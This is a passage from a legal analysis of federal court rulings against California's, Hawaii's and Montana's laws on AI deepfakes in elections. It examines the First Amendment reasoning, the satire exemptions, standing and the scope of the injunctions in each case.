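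Candidates, campaign committees, elections officials and any "recipient", meaning anyone who saw or heard the content, could sue for damages, a court order to stop its distribution, or both. Courts had to give these cases priority. A plaintiff needed clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than most civil cases require. The rules on legal fees favoured people who wanted content taken down, because only a winning plaintiff could recover fees in a suit for such an order, while whichever side won could recover them in a damages suit.

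### The preliminary injunction of October 2024

Mendez ruled on Kohls's request without a hearing. In the 2024 order, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California found that Kohls would probably win on the claims that AB 2839 violated the First Amendment on its face, that the satire label was compelled speech, and that the law violated the free-speech clause of California's constitution. Mendez called most of the statute "a hammer instead of a scalpel" and put off deciding whether the law was too vague.

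California mainly argued that *Alvarez* leaves lies unprotected if they cause tangible harm. Mendez replied that harm to "electoral integrity" is not among the harms *Alvarez* covers. This is a fair reading, but two of his supporting arguments are weaker.

Mendez relied on *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964) for the rule that government cannot punish people for libelling it. That rule fits AB 2839's clause on voting machines quite well, but not its clause on candidates, many of whom hold no office. Even officials can sue under *Sullivan* over defamatory lies told with the same malice that AB 2839 required. Mendez also suggested that the law might punish someone for publishing AI-generated estimates of voter turnout, but such estimates do not depict a candidate, an official or a piece of equipment. His 2025 opinion repeats neither argument.

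The order left one small provision in force, which required audio labels to be spoken at the beginning and end of a recording, and at least every two minutes in longer ones. Neither side had specifically raised this provision, and Mendez thought it reasonable on its face. It probably had no effect on its own, because it described the form of a label that candidates and satirists could use to avoid the ban, which Mendez had just blocked.

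California did not appeal, according to the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute. The court then combined Kohls's case with others, including one brought by the satirical website The Babylon Bee and Kelly Chang Rickert, who also posts political humour. Both sides asked for summary judgment, and Mendez heard them on 5 August 2025.

### Content, viewpoint and speaker

Mendez explained his final decision in *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, 2025), cited as *Kohls v. Bonta*, 797 F. Supp. 3d 1177. He first found that AB 2839 was content-based because it applied only to speech about candidates, officials and voting, and treated false depictions differently from true ones. California agreed that a content-based restriction on political speech must at least pass strict scrutiny.

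The judge then found viewpoint discrimination, because the law punished fakes that could harm a candidate or undermine confidence in a result, but not fakes that could help a candidate or increase confidence. This finding is right for the clauses on confidence, which banned a fabricated video of an elections official admitting to fraud but allowed one of the same official vouching for a botched count.

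The candidate clause is less clear. It covered content likely to harm the prospects of "a candidate", who need not be the one in the video. If a campaign faked a video of its candidate rescuing a child from a fire and voters believed it, her rival's prospects would suffer. The exception for candidates who faked themselves also suggests that the ban covered flattering fakes, because candidates rarely publish material that damages them and would hardly need an exception for it.

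Mendez did not consider this reading, and California had done little to suggest it. In their 2024 brief, Bonta and colleagues paraphrased the clause as protecting "the candidate's" reputation or prospects. The broader reading would have helped the state answer the charge of viewpoint discrimination but weakened its case in other respects, because a law against any fake that might reduce any candidate's votes covers even more speech.

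Mendez also objected that the law treated some speakers better than others. Candidates could publish labelled fakes of themselves and broadcasters had their own exemptions, while he described speakers such as the plaintiffs as "categorically barred". That overstates the difference, because satirists could publish on the same terms as candidates if they used the label. Only people who made a serious fake of somebody else and did not work for a news organisation had no exemption. In 2024 the state had defended the exemptions by arguing that campaign finance law also gives candidates special freedom, that the press has a recognised constitutional role, and that a legislature may deal with the worst part of a problem first. Mendez did not answer these points directly. The first two seem reasonable, though they do not explain why anyone else could not publish a labelled fake.

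### Was the content unprotected anyway?

California again compared AB 2839 to laws against defamation and fraud. Mendez rejected the fraud comparison because AB 2839 did not require reliance or actual injury. The Eighth Circuit later rejected the same comparison for Minnesota's law on voting information.

The judge objected that AB 2839, unlike defamation law, covered content "reasonably likely" to cause harm, so somebody could sue before any harm occurred. This difference is smaller than he suggested, because courts in defamation cases also consider whether a statement tends to damage a reputation. His point that harm to "electoral prospects" goes beyond defamation is much stronger.

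The Electronic Privacy Information Center (2025), which filed a brief supporting California, compared AB 2839 to laws against impersonating officials and misusing a person's likeness. But it conceded that AB 2839 "sweeps more broadly", and Mendez quoted that concession.

Mendez thought the most significant difference between AB 2839 and defamation law was who could sue. A defamation claim belongs to the person whose reputation suffered. AB 2839 let any viewer sue, even over content the defendant had only republished, and Mendez feared that people would use malicious lawsuits to silence their opponents. The state had answered in 2024 that plaintiffs would still need standing and clear and convincing evidence. The standing requirement offered little protection, because the statute gave everyone who had watched the video a right to sue. The evidence requirement, which Mendez did not mention,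 was a real safeguard, but a comedian would still have to hire a lawyer to benefit from it.

### The interest the court accepted

The plaintiffs argued that such a selective law did not serve California's interest in fair elections. Mendez disagreed, citing Supreme Court decisions that recognise a compelling interest in protecting the election process and protecting voters from confusion. He also relied on the legislative record, which included the fake Biden robocall in New Hampshire, and on the state's expert, who described research on how deepfakes can change voters' choices, discourage them from voting and reduce their trust in results.

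Mendez found that California had shown a real risk, so the state did better than Minnesota's county attorneys had in *281 Care Committee*. Other states can cite his opinion to argue that they may regulate deepfakes in some way.

### Where the tailoring failed

The judge's main objection was that AB 2839 covered too much protected speech. The state had tried to avoid this objection in 2024 by listing seven requirements for liability, including knowledge, malice, digital manipulation and likely harm.

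As the state pointed out, the conditions make AB 2839 narrower than Ohio's law on campaign lies. But most of them don't protect satirists, because any AI parody of a candidate is digital, concerns an election, shows something that never happened, and comes from someone who knows all this. Only two conditions separate legal parody from illegal parody, and both depend on how other people react: whether a reasonable person would believe it and whether it is likely to do harm.

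Mendez did not discuss the state's most useful precedent, *Winter v. Wolnitzek* (2016), in which the Sixth Circuit upheld a ban on certain false statements by judicial candidates and distinguished that ban from Ohio's law. The case might not have changed the result, since courts give states more room to regulate judicial candidates than other politicians.

The opinion then considers measures that would restrict less speech, including existing law. Mendez wrote that people could already sue for defamation, invasion of privacy or copyright infringement, and he cited a Ninth Circuit decision that a state fails strict scrutiny if other laws would achieve its purpose. But defamation, privacy and copyright laws protect individuals, whereas California wanted to protect the election, and they do not cover all the same content. A fake video of a voting machine switching votes may defame nobody. The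 copyright in a campaign video may belong to someone other than the candidate, and copying a voice does not necessarily infringe any copyright.

California's older deepfake law offered a stronger comparison, since it allowed labelled fakes and let only the depicted candidate sue. The state had to show that less restrictive measures would fail, and this earlier law was already one such measure. Mendez did not discuss it in either ruling.

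He also suggested ways to narrow AB 2839. California could have limited it to falsehoods that interfere with voting or intimidate voters, or to falsehoods about checkable facts such as the date and place of an election. These limits would serve a smaller goal, since a law about polling dates would not cover a fabricated video of a candidate taking a bribe. The Eighth Circuit's 2026 ruling against Minnesota also makes it less certain that a ban on lies about voting would survive. His other suggestion was to let only candidates who had suffered actual harm sue. This is better because it would keep the fake bribe video illegal while removing most potential plaintiffs. California gave no good reason for letting every viewer sue.

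Finally, Mendez thought California could rely on counterspeech, including fact-checking and public education. The state's expert said that deepfakes are "sticky" and spread too fast for governments to counteract. The plaintiffs' expert pointed to Community Notes, which lets X users add corrections to posts, and Grok, an AI chatbot on X, as solutions that people were already using at scale. Mendez concluded that the state had offered no substantial evidence that such alternatives would not work.

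This is the least satisfying part of the opinion. Whether corrections work against deepfakes looks like a disputed fact, which should normally rule out summary judgment. Mendez avoided resolving the dispute by relying on the burden of proof, which strict scrutiny places on the state. That is defensible, especially since the law had other faults that expert evidence could not have fixed. But he did not hold a trial on the question, so his ruling is poor evidence that counterspeech works. California's evidence had gaps too. The state argued in its 2024 brief that fact-checking deepfakes can be ineffective or even counterproductive, but the research it cited concerned unfounded claims of voter fraud.

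### Why the whole law fell

California argued that even if some uses of AB 2839 were unconstitutional, Mendez should weigh them against the legitimate ones, as the Supreme Court had required in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024). Mendez conceded that the law had legitimate uses, such as against defamatory fakes, but held that he did not need to weigh them because a law that discriminates by viewpoint does so in every application. He relied on *Iancu v. Brunetti* (2019), in which the Supreme Court struck down a ban on registering "immoral or scandalous" trademarks.

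The viewpoint finding therefore matters more than it first appears. If the candidate clause also covered flattering fakes, the shortcut would not work there, and Mendez would have had to compare the clause's good and bad uses properly. He added that the bad uses would "regularly outweigh" the good ones, but he gave little support for this beyond the law's breadth.

The state also argued that the plaintiffs had nothing to fear from the law, because their work was obviously parody and so did not look authentic. The advocacy group Common Cause likewise said the law did not restrict obviously fake, humorous content. California's examples of such content in 2024 included Donald Trump or Kamala Harris as Superman, crossing the Delaware in George Washington's place, or taking the first step on the moon.

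Mendez replied that some people had mistaken the plaintiffs' videos for real ones. He was probably right that AB 2839 covered some parody, since its satire exception would otherwise have been pointless. However, he went too far in saying that content need only "falsely appear . . . authentic" in some respect, because he left out the words "to a reasonable person", which protected the Superman video. He also held that the mandatory label for satire was unconstitutional, so the exception could not save the law.

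### Vagueness and the Harris video

Mendez ruled separately that AB 2839 was void for vagueness. He gave the example of a satirical AI video in which a candidate calls for open borders. The video might offend some voters but please her base, so nobody could say in advance whether it would harm her prospects. Nobody could predict whether content would "undermine confidence" in an election result, either.

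In its 2024 brief, California made three arguments against the claim that the law was too vague. It said the harm standard came from defamation law, but that standard works for harm to reputation, not for harm to electoral prospects. It said the malice requirement gave people fair warning, but knowing that a video is fake does not tell its maker how voters will react. It also said vagueness matters less when a law carries no criminal penalties. That is true, but courts still require more clarity when such a law restricts speech.

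The state's handling of Kohls's Harris parody weakened its case. X Corp.'s *Answering Brief of Plaintiff-Appellee X Corp* (2026) quotes Newsom as saying in September 2024 that he had "just signed a bill to make this illegal in the state of California". Days later, the state's lawyers told Mendez that a voter who saw Elon Musk's repost could have believed the video was real. In 2025 they argued that the plaintiffs' humour fell outside the law. At the August hearing, the state's lawyer would not say whether AB 2839 covered the video and, according to X Corp., said only that one could argue it either way.

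The refusal by California's lawyer to classify Kohls's video was significant because that video had prompted the governor to call for a ban, and the state had had a year to think about it. If the state's own lawyers could not say whether the video was illegal, Kohls could hardly have known before he posted it. Such a refusal would normally prove little, since every law has borderline cases and lawyers avoid unnecessary concessions.

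### Could any part survive?

AB 2839 had a severability clause, which is meant to preserve the valid parts of a statute if a court strikes down others. California proposed removing only the label's size requirement so that satirists could use a smaller label.

Mendez refused, reasoning that without the ban the law would require labels on satire but not on serious fakes meant to deceive, which are more dangerous. He also struck down the audio rule he had spared in 2024, because it appeared in the part of the statute about candidates who portray themselves and therefore singled out particular speakers. His reasoning about satire is sound only because he had already rejected the ban. If the ban had survived, serious fakes would have been illegal and a smaller label for satire would have made sense.

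### The injunction and the appeal

Mendez barred Attorney General Bonta, Secretary of State Shirley Weber and anyone acting with them from enforcing AB 2839 "against the named Plaintiffs", meaning Kohls, The Babylon Bee and Rickert. The 2024 injunction had no such limit. Mendez did not explain the change, but in June 2025 the Supreme Court had held in *Trump v. CASA* that federal judges probably cannot issue injunctions broader than the plaintiffs need.

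Axios counted California's law among those that courts had permanently blocked, but the order formally protects only three plaintiffs. It also does not bind private citizens, whom AB 2839 relied on to bring lawsuits. In principle, a candidate could still sue another satirist under the law in a California state court, where the judge would not have to follow Mendez's ruling. The satirist could raise the same constitutional objections and cite a detailed federal opinion in support.

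California appears not to have appealed this judgment. It did file an appeal on 19 September 2025, but the briefs are about AB 2655, the law on platforms. The case name in the Ninth Circuit could suggest that the appeal covers both laws, because it still includes Kohls, The Babylon Bee and Rickert, but X Corp. quotes the state's own opening brief as saying that the appeal "solely" concerns whether AB 2655 treats platforms as publishers. Liberty Legal Foundation (2026), which filed a brief urging the Ninth Circuit to protect free speech, also treats AB 2655 as the law at issue. Kohls's lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, who would have had to defend his victory over AB 2839 if the state had challenged it, describe the March 2026 answering brief purely as an argument about AB 2655.

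The dates are also consistent with an appeal of the AB 2655 judgment, since a losing party normally has 30 days to appeal and 19 September was the thirtieth day after that judgment. Even if California's notice of appeal mentioned both rulings, a party usually gives up any point it leaves out of its opening brief. The Ninth Circuit is therefore very unlikely to review Mendez's analysis of AB 2839 in this case, and judges in Hawaii and Montana could follow his reasoning but did not have to.

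## Why did Hawaii's law fail when it was written differently?

Hawaii's Act 191 set a lower threshold for harm than California's AB 2839, added criminal penalties, and let anybody publish a labeled deepfake. Judge Shanlyn Park struck it down on 30 January 2026 in *Babylon Bee v. Lopez*, 818 F. Supp. 3d 1181, one working day before its restrictions were due to resume for the election year. She agreed with Mendez's California ruling on most points. Hawaii's wording avoided one fault Mendez had found, but only by covering even more speech.

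### What Act 191 prohibited

Hawaii's legislators acted in the spring of 2024, after the fake Biden robocall in New Hampshire. Civil Beat's *Lawmakers Move to Curb Use of Deepfakes in Political Ads* (2024) also mentioned that Ron DeSantis's presidential campaign had circulated fabricated images of Donald Trump hugging the government scientist Anthony Fauci. Only one legislator, Senator Brenton Awa, had opposed the bill by then. The bill became law in July 2024, according to Alliance Defending Freedom's *The Babylon Bee challenges Hawaii law criminalizing political memes, satire* (2025), a press release from the conservative legal group that brought the lawsuit. The final text did not explicitly exempt parody or satire.

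The central rule, in the Hawaii State Legislature's *Distribution of materially deceptive media; prohibited; penalties*, was that nobody could "recklessly distribute" materially deceptive media "in reckless disregard of the risk" of harming a candidate's reputation or electoral prospects, or of changing how people vote. It applied in every even-numbered year from the first working day of February until the general election, which in 2026 meant 2 February to 3 November.

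Media counted as materially deceptive only if it was an advertisement, was made with AI or other "digital technology", showed a person saying or doing something that never happened, and would convince a reasonable viewer or listener that it had. The advertisement requirement limited the law very little, because "advertisement" meant any communication that identified a candidate or ballot question and took a side, apart from items such as bumper stickers. An unpaid post or a text message could qualify.

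Broadcasters, cable operators and satellite services were exempt unless they helped make the fake. Online platforms were exempt unless they knew the content was deceptive and intended to deceive a Hawaii resident. Everyone else could avoid liability by adding a label, which is why The Volokh Conspiracy's *Hawaii Deceptive Election-Related Deepfake Disclaimer Requirement Struck Down* (2026) calls the law a disclaimer requirement. Labels on videos had to meet the same size and duration rules as California's. Anyone who edited existing material also had to cite the original.

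A first violation was a petty misdemeanour, the lowest grade of crime in Hawaii. A second within five years was a full misdemeanour, and a violation intended to cause violence was a felony. The state's Campaign Spending Commission could impose fines or refer cases to prosecutors.

| | California, AB 2839 | Hawaii, Act 191 |
|---|---|---|
| State of mind | Knowing distribution, with malice | Reckless distribution, in reckless disregard of the risk |
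| How probable the effect had to be | "Reasonably likely" | A risk was enough |
| Which effects counted | Harm to a candidate's reputation or prospects; falsely undermining confidence in a result | Harm to a candidate's reputation or prospects; any change in how people vote |
| Who could publish with a label | Satirists, and candidates depicting themselves | Anyone |
| Who could enforce it | Candidates, committees, elections officials and anyone who saw the content, through civil suits | Prosecutors and the commission; also depicted people, candidates and voter organisations, through civil suits |

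### The plaintiffs and their planned posts

The Babylon Bee, which was already suing California, and Dawn O'Brien, a Hawaii resident, filed their case on 4 June 2025. The Bee's website has more than 20 million viewers a month, about 10,000 of them in Hawaii, according to Park's opinion (U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii, *Order (1) Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment*, 2026). The Bee planned to publish altered images of Hawaii candidates like those it had already made of national politicians. O'Brien had about 7,500 followers on Facebook and 2,700 on Instagram.

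O'Brien wanted to oppose the re-election of Josh Green, the Democratic governor who had signed Act 191. Her planned posts included an AI-generated image of Trump endorsing Green, and others in which Green held a sign saying that free speech was cancelled or that satire needed a label. She was unwilling to add a disclaimer, so she said she would not post them while the law was in force.

The state argued that neither plaintiff had standing, because a reasonable viewer cannot, by definition, believe satire and because the Act covered only explicit appeals to vote for or against a candidate. Park answered that the plaintiffs needed only an arguable reading of the law at this stage, and that they had one. The Act had no exception for satire, and the Ninth Circuit had refused in 2015 to narrow Hawaii's definition of an advertisement. At a hearing in December 2025, the state's lawyer conceded that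 O'Brien's images, taken on their own, could arguably be advertisements.

As evidence that people might believe the Bee's work, Park noted that readers had mistaken its stories for news, fact-checkers had examined them, and some of its headlines had later come true. Some of this evidence is weak, because a joke that comes true may have fooled nobody when it first appeared, and a headline is little evidence of whether an image would look real. But Park did not need this evidence for O'Brien's pictures of Green, which were realistic.

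The officials had also never promised not to enforce the law against the plaintiffs, and Park thought this was enough to make the threat credible. She added that candidates and voter organisations could sue if injury or deception was only likely. The state argued that O'Brien was in no danger because she planned to keep quiet. Park disagreed, because self-censorship is itself an injury.

### Recklessness instead of malice

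Hawaii's law required recklessness about whether a video was genuine, which is almost the same as the malice that California's law required. The laws differed more on the effect on voters. Hawaii's law also applied recklessness there, so the test was whether the speaker had disregarded a risk of harm rather than whether the fake was likely to cause it, as in California.

Neither requirement protects satirists. O'Brien knew that Trump had not endorsed Green, and she told the court that she either intended her posts to take votes away from Green or would disregard the risk that they might. If Hawaii had copied California's malice requirement, her posts would still have been illegal.

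Park gave the wording more weight. She thought the mental-state requirement did not limit the law at all and made its central rule harder to understand. She did not consider that criminal law usually defines recklessness as consciously ignoring a *substantial and unjustifiable* risk. That definition would have excluded posts with only a remote chance of affecting anyone's vote, but O'Brien still could not have used it to tell whether a picture of Green with a silly sign carried a substantial risk.

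### Risk instead of likelihood

Park observed that defamation and fraud typically require actual or tangible harm. Act 191 required only what she called a "speculative and unquantifiable" risk of harm, so it went further than either.

Mendez had made the same objection to California's stricter phrase, "reasonably likely", so Hawaii would probably have lost even if it had copied that phrase. Requiring actual harm would have met both judges' objection, but it would also have prevented the state from acting before a fake caused harm.

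The effects Act 191 covered were a bigger problem than how likely they had to be. The law applied to media that risked "changing the voting behavior of voters", whether or not the change hurt a candidate. Nearly all political speech aims to change how people vote, so this condition excluded very little.

The same clause helped Hawaii in one way. Because the law covered fakes that helped candidates as well as fakes that hurt them, Park found that it did not discriminate by viewpoint on its face. She thought it probably would in practice, because candidates do not sue over fakes that win them votes. But their opponents might well sue, and Act 191 allowed them to. Prosecutors might still favour one side, but that is a weaker ground for striking down a law than viewpoint discrimination in its text.

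Park applied strict scrutiny anyway. The state conceded that the law regulated speech by subject and distinguished between speakers. Regulating speech by subject was enough on its own to require strict scrutiny, so the exemptions for broadcasters and platforms probably made little difference.

Park had not clearly found that Hawaii's law discriminated by viewpoint, which mattered when the state asked her to weigh the law's constitutional applications against its unconstitutional ones, as *Moody v. NetChoice* requires. Mendez had held that he could skip this step because AB 2839 discriminated by viewpoint. Park was unsure she could skip it for a law that discriminated only by content and speaker, so she did the weighing "in an abundance of caution".

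Hawaii lost that comparison as well. The law applied to content conveyed "by any means", and the state's lawyer conceded that this included a direct message that only one person saw. Park also worried that "digital technology" could include even the smallest alteration to an image. That worry seems exaggerated, because brightening a photograph does not make viewers believe someone did something they didn't. The direct message is a much better example, since the state could hardly claim that one private joke endangered an election.

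### The less restrictive measures

Park accepted that Hawaii had a compelling interest in protecting its elections, although the state's record was thin. The record did not show whether the legislature had considered any real deepfake that had affected an election, even though Civil Beat had reported on the New Hampshire robocall while the bill was pending. The state's experts partly filled this gap with research suggesting that deepfakes can confuse voters, discourage them from voting and reduce trust in news. But Park found no research in the record to support the legislature's claim that deepfakes also lead to electoral violence.

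The state did not deny that it could have tried measures that restricted less speech. It argued only that they would work less well. Park considered several:

- **Counterspeech.** Hawaii could publish corrections or set up a database of deceptive content. The state's expert thought that deepfakes spread too fast for this, while the plaintiffs' expert cited studies in which crowd-sourced fact-checks reduced the spread of misinformation.
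- **Education.** The state could teach voters to recognise deceptive content. Its own expert agreed that people with better media literacy are less likely to believe political deepfakes, but said that teaching them would cost more than a ban.
- **Existing law.** Hawaii already prohibited knowingly publishing false information about when, where or how to vote, or about a candidate's withdrawal. Candidates could also sue for defamation.
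- **Fewer plaintiffs.** The legislature could let only candidates who had suffered actual harm sue, and only over speech that the First Amendment does not protect.

Her treatment of counterspeech has the same weakness as Mendez's. She said that a judge does not weigh evidence at summary judgment, but found counterspeech a viable alternative "despite the competing evidence". In her defence, both sides had told her that no important fact was in dispute, and the state had the burden of proof.

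The judge's argument about media literacy education was stronger, because the Supreme Court has held that a state may not restrict speech merely to save money or effort. But the state's expert had agreed only that media literacy helps, not that it would work as well as a ban or that Hawaii could teach enough voters before the next election.

The state was weakest on whether existing law was enough, partly because of its own argument. To show that Act 191 had many legitimate uses, the state wrote that "much of what Act 191 restricts would also constitute unprotected defamation". Park took this as a reason to think that defamation law could already cover much of what the act restricts. Any state defending a broad deepfake law faces this difficulty. It has to explain why defamation law isn't enough, but if it says that its own law covers much more than defamation, it concedes that it is restricting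 protected speech.

### Crime instead of private suits

Park also held the law void for vagueness. Speakers had to guess how risky a post was, and officials had to rely solely on their own judgement of that risk when deciding whom to pursue. A governor's appointees might see more risk in jokes about the governor than in jokes about the governor's opponent.

Mendez had feared that political opponents would misuse AB 2839, since anybody who saw a video could sue. Public enforcement might have reduced that danger, because prosecutors can decline a frivolous complaint. But Hawaii also allowed private suits, so it gained little from adding prosecutors. And because its law carried criminal penalties, Hawaii couldn't argue, as California could, that courts tolerate more vagueness in a law without them.

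But the law did not fail because of its criminal penalties. Park hardly discussed them in her vagueness ruling, and her reasons would apply equally to a law that imposed only fines.

### The injunction and Hawaii's response

Park permanently barred the "State Defendants" from enforcing Act 191. Her opinion defines them as the attorney general, the members of the Campaign Spending Commission and Honolulu's prosecuting attorney. The order does not name the prosecutors of Hawaii's other counties, or the candidates and organisations that the Act allowed to sue. Unlike Mendez's final order, it does not limit the protection to the plaintiffs, and Park did not discuss *Trump v. CASA*, the 2025 Supreme Court decision against injunctions broader than plaintiffs need. Calvert (2026), in *Regulating Political Deepfakes*, welcomed the ruling as a victory for satiric commentary, but it also prevents those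 officials from using the Act against someone who makes a malicious fake.

Hawaii chose not to appeal, according to Alliance Defending Freedom's *The Babylon Bee Victorious in Lawsuit Challenging Anti-Free-Speech Law in Hawaii*, so the Ninth Circuit was not asked to narrow the order. The state instead agreed to pay the plaintiffs $118,237.47 in legal fees and costs. Under the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii's *Joint Fourth Stipulation to Extend Time to File Bill of Costs* (2026), the payment depends on the legislature approving the money in its 2027 session.

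The legislature did not replace Act 191 in 2026. Ballotpedia's *Hawaii enacts seven election bills in 2026 session* (2026) lists no measure dealing with deepfakes. On 14 July, Green signed Act 247, a general law on AI imitations of people (Hawaii State Legislature, *Relating to Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). It prohibits knowingly publishing a realistic imitation of someone without consent if the imitation causes harm, promotes a product or service, or serves a purpose such as fraud or defamation. The person depicted can sue, and the attorney general can seek a court order in cases of widespread harm.

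Park's ruling came up while legislators were drafting Act 247. In February, *Testimony of the Department of the Attorney General* (2026) warned that the bill's definition of "distribute" used the same words as Act 191's, "by any means". The final version covers only content released to the public. The Hawaii State Legislature's *Conference Committee Report* (2026) records that legislators also removed a requirement to label imitations published without consent.

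Act 247 may not help candidates much. It lists election interference among the misuses of deepfakes, but it exempts parody, satire and "political or educational expression". If someone fabricated a video of a candidate taking a bribe, the candidate could claim harm to her reputation, but the maker could reply that an attack on a politician is political expression.

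## Why was Montana's law blocked seven weeks before the election?

Montana's SB 25 looked easier to defend than the laws in California and Hawaii. It exempted satire without requiring a label, and it allowed other deepfakes if they were labeled. In the spring of 2026, Republican candidates used the law against a former Republican legislator and his political committee, who had mailed voters doctored photographs of the candidates. On 16 September, 48 days before the general election, Judge Susan Watters of the federal trial court in Montana barred the state from enforcing the law against those two plaintiffs. She found that it probably violated the First Amendment because it restricted speech by content and viewpoint and was not narrowly tailored.

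### What SB 25 prohibits

The legislature passed SB 25 in 2025. The law, as quoted in the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's brief for the plaintiffs, defines a deepfake as AI-generated or synthetic content that appears "to a reasonable person to depict" somebody saying or doing something that did not happen. Such content also counts if it gives a reasonable person a "fundamentally different understanding or impression" of somebody's appearance, actions or speech than the unaltered original would. In either case, its maker must have intended to injure the reputation of a candidate or party "or otherwise deceive a voter". Minor edits that do not change the meaning are exempt.

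The first test does not clearly require anybody to be fooled. The laws in California and Hawaii covered only content that a reasonable person would believe, but Montana's wording depends on what an image appears to depict. A picture of a senator riding a dragon could meet that test even if nobody believed he rode one. The legislature probably had convincing fakes in mind, since the label it wrote includes the words "falsely appears to be authentic or truthful".

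Under SB 25, anyone who distributes a deepfake is liable if they "knew or should have known" it was one. The institute calls this negligence and notes that the standard is looser than California's or Hawaii's. The criticism is fair for people who pass on somebody else's fake, but the standard makes little difference to people who create their own. The law requires neither harm nor a risk of harm, so a fake that changes nobody's vote can still be illegal.

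The law applies only to people working in "an official election capacity", a phrase it does not define. The literal meaning fits a county elections clerk better than a political committee. However, the legislature also exempted news organisations, which it would hardly have needed to do if the law covered only election officials. Montana's election regulator, the Commissioner of Political Practices, accepted complaints against a committee, so he presumably thought the phrase included campaigners as well as people who run elections.

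The ban lasts 60 days. The institute's brief counts back from the start of voting, while press reports count back from the election. But the brief also says the autumn period would open in September, which fits the press count, since 60 days before 3 November is 4 September.

A candidate or party can sue for a court order and up to $10,000 in damages, on a fast timetable and without proving any loss. A candidate can also file an administrative complaint with the commissioner, which can lead to civil penalties, then a misdemeanour prosecution and eventually a felony prosecution. The maximum sentence is two years in state prison, according to the lawsuit's complaint, quoted in Drew's *Digitally altered political mailers spur lawsuit over Montana AI law*.

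### The mailers and the complaints

Dan Bartel, a former state senator from Lewistown, is the treasurer of Accountability in State Government, an independent committee that sends voters mailers about legislators' records. In the 2026 Republican primaries, it targeted three candidates who Bartel's lawyer, Matthew Monforton, said had been on "the wrong side" of issues important to conservatives.

Two of them were Jennifer Carlson, a former legislator running for a state House seat outside Bozeman, and Representative Eric Albus, who was running for the state Senate. The mailers showed each of them with a pride flag and a button displaying preferred pronouns. The committee had digitally added the flags and buttons to real photographs. Another mailer showed Representative Llew Jones, also a Senate candidate, at a petrol pump where the price was an "arm" and a "leg". Ten-dollar bills came out of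 the pump, according to Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Accountability in State Government and Dan Bartel v. Austin Knudsen* (2026), the lawyers' page about the case.

Carlson and Albus complained to the commissioner, Christopher Gallus. A third complaint concerned the Jones mailer. In most accounts, all three candidates complained, but the lawyers' page also mentions "political allies", so someone else may have filed the third complaint. Gallus's office received the complaints on 28 April and 4 May, according to *Declaration of Commissioner Christopher J. Gallus* (Gallus, 2026). In letters to the committee, he said he was investigating and set a deadline for its response.

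Bartel and the committee sued Gallus, Attorney General Austin Knudsen and Lewis and Clark County Attorney Kevin Downs on 6 May.

Carlson made a stronger argument for the law when she told Drew that it did not stop Bartel's committee from lying about her or altering her photograph, but only required it to disclose the alteration. Senator Janet Ellis, the Democrat who sponsored SB 25, also described it as a disclosure rule in KTVQ's *Montana law restricting AI-generated political content heard in federal court* (2026). The plaintiffs also objected to the disclosure, arguing that it would force them to call their own message false.

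### Was the Carlson mailer a deepfake?

The text of the mailer about Carlson accused her of voting to give taxpayers' money to "organizations pushing woke nonsense". The vote was on House Bill 9, a regular bill that funds cultural grants. In 2023 it funded 65 organisations, including museums, symphonies and art galleries, and the mailer highlighted three for their programming. The bill passed the House 95 to 5 and the Senate 37 to 12, both under Republican control. Bartel, then a senator, also voted for it. Monforton said Bartel now considers his vote a mistake.

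Whether the picture deceives depends on how a reader interprets it. It could be read as a comment on Carlson's vote that exaggerates her support for organisations Bartel dislikes, or as a real photograph of her holding a pride flag, which would be false. Bartel told the court that he intended only the comment. But people do hold pride flags and wear pronoun buttons, so a reader could take the scene literally. The plaintiffs' lawyers said the buttons were oversized, which may have suggested to some readers that the picture wasn't real. Jones's mailer is much easier to recognise as exaggeration, because no petrol station literally charges an arm and a leg.

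Newspaper cartoonists often attach symbols to politicians, and readers know that the drawings don't record real events. A realistic image using the same symbol looks like a record of one. This problem can arise without AI. In May, Gallus received a complaint about a video advertisement that put Barack Obama and a politician named John Fitzpatrick in the same frame. Schreiber (2026) answered in *Schreiber HD 76 Response* that the video used separately sourced images "to make a rhetorical point" and did not depict the two men meeting. Someone watching the video for thirty seconds may not see that distinction, even though it is obvious to whoever edited it.

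SB 25 exempts satire and parody but defines neither. The state suggested borrowing definitions from copyright law, according to Monforton and Schulman (2026), in *Reply Brief in Support of Plaintiffs’ Motion for Preliminary Injunction*. One covers work that attacks its subject "through irony, derision, or wit". Carlson's mailer derides her, but the joke works only for readers who know that she is unlikely to carry a pride flag. A voter who knows nothing about her could take the picture literally. Because the definition does not require the audience to get the joke, the mailer could be satire and still deceive people.

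The exemption therefore helps Bartel, but it also helps campaigns that want to deceive, because many attack advertisements contain some derision. If Gallus had exempted only satire that readers recognise, speakers would have had to predict readers' reactions, as they did in California and Hawaii.

The rule about intent does not settle the question either, because it can be read in two ways. Bartel presumably wanted Republicans to think less of Carlson. If intending to injure her reputation is enough, his mailer meets that requirement even if he expected everyone to understand the metaphor. But the words "or *otherwise* deceive a voter" could mean that the injury has to come from deception, in which case an honest metaphor would be legal. Carlson thought the mailer broke the law, while Gallus eventually decided it did not.

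The most misleading part of the mailer may have been its text, which said that Carlson had "joined every Democrat" in the vote. A reader would not guess from this that nearly every House Republican had voted the same way. SB 25 does not cover statements that are true but misleading, and a label on the photograph would not have corrected this one.

### Why the promised dismissals did not end the case

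Montana's main argument against standing was that Bartel had no reason to fear the law because his mailers were legal. The state called his pictures "visual metaphors" and said they fitted "squarely within the exception for satire or parody", while Bartel's lawyers argued that the mailers might be illegal. California and Hawaii had also told judges that their laws did not cover the plaintiffs' satire.

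In their 17 August reply, Monforton and Schulman wrote that the candidates who had complained evidently disagreed with the state about what counted as satire. They added that their clients only had to show that the law *arguably* covered the mailers, and that Gallus had not dismissed any of the complaints.

Three days later, on the eve of the hearing, Gallus told the court that he would dismiss all of them. He had concluded that the mailers used "humorous or outlandish images" to criticise voting records and that he needed no further facts, according to Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Montana Election Regulator Concedes HLLI Client’s AI Political Mailers Are Protected Satire* (2026). Adam Schulman, one of the plaintiffs' lawyers, accused the state of trying to avoid a ruling. The timing supports his suspicion, although Schulman's brief had criticised Gallus for not taking this step.

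Watters held that the plaintiffs had standing and that the promised dismissals had not made the case moot, according to AI Challenge Watch. She considered the plaintiffs' fear of enforcement legitimate because of the complaints and Gallus's actions (Lutey, 2026, *Federal court blocks Montana’s AI campaign ad law*).

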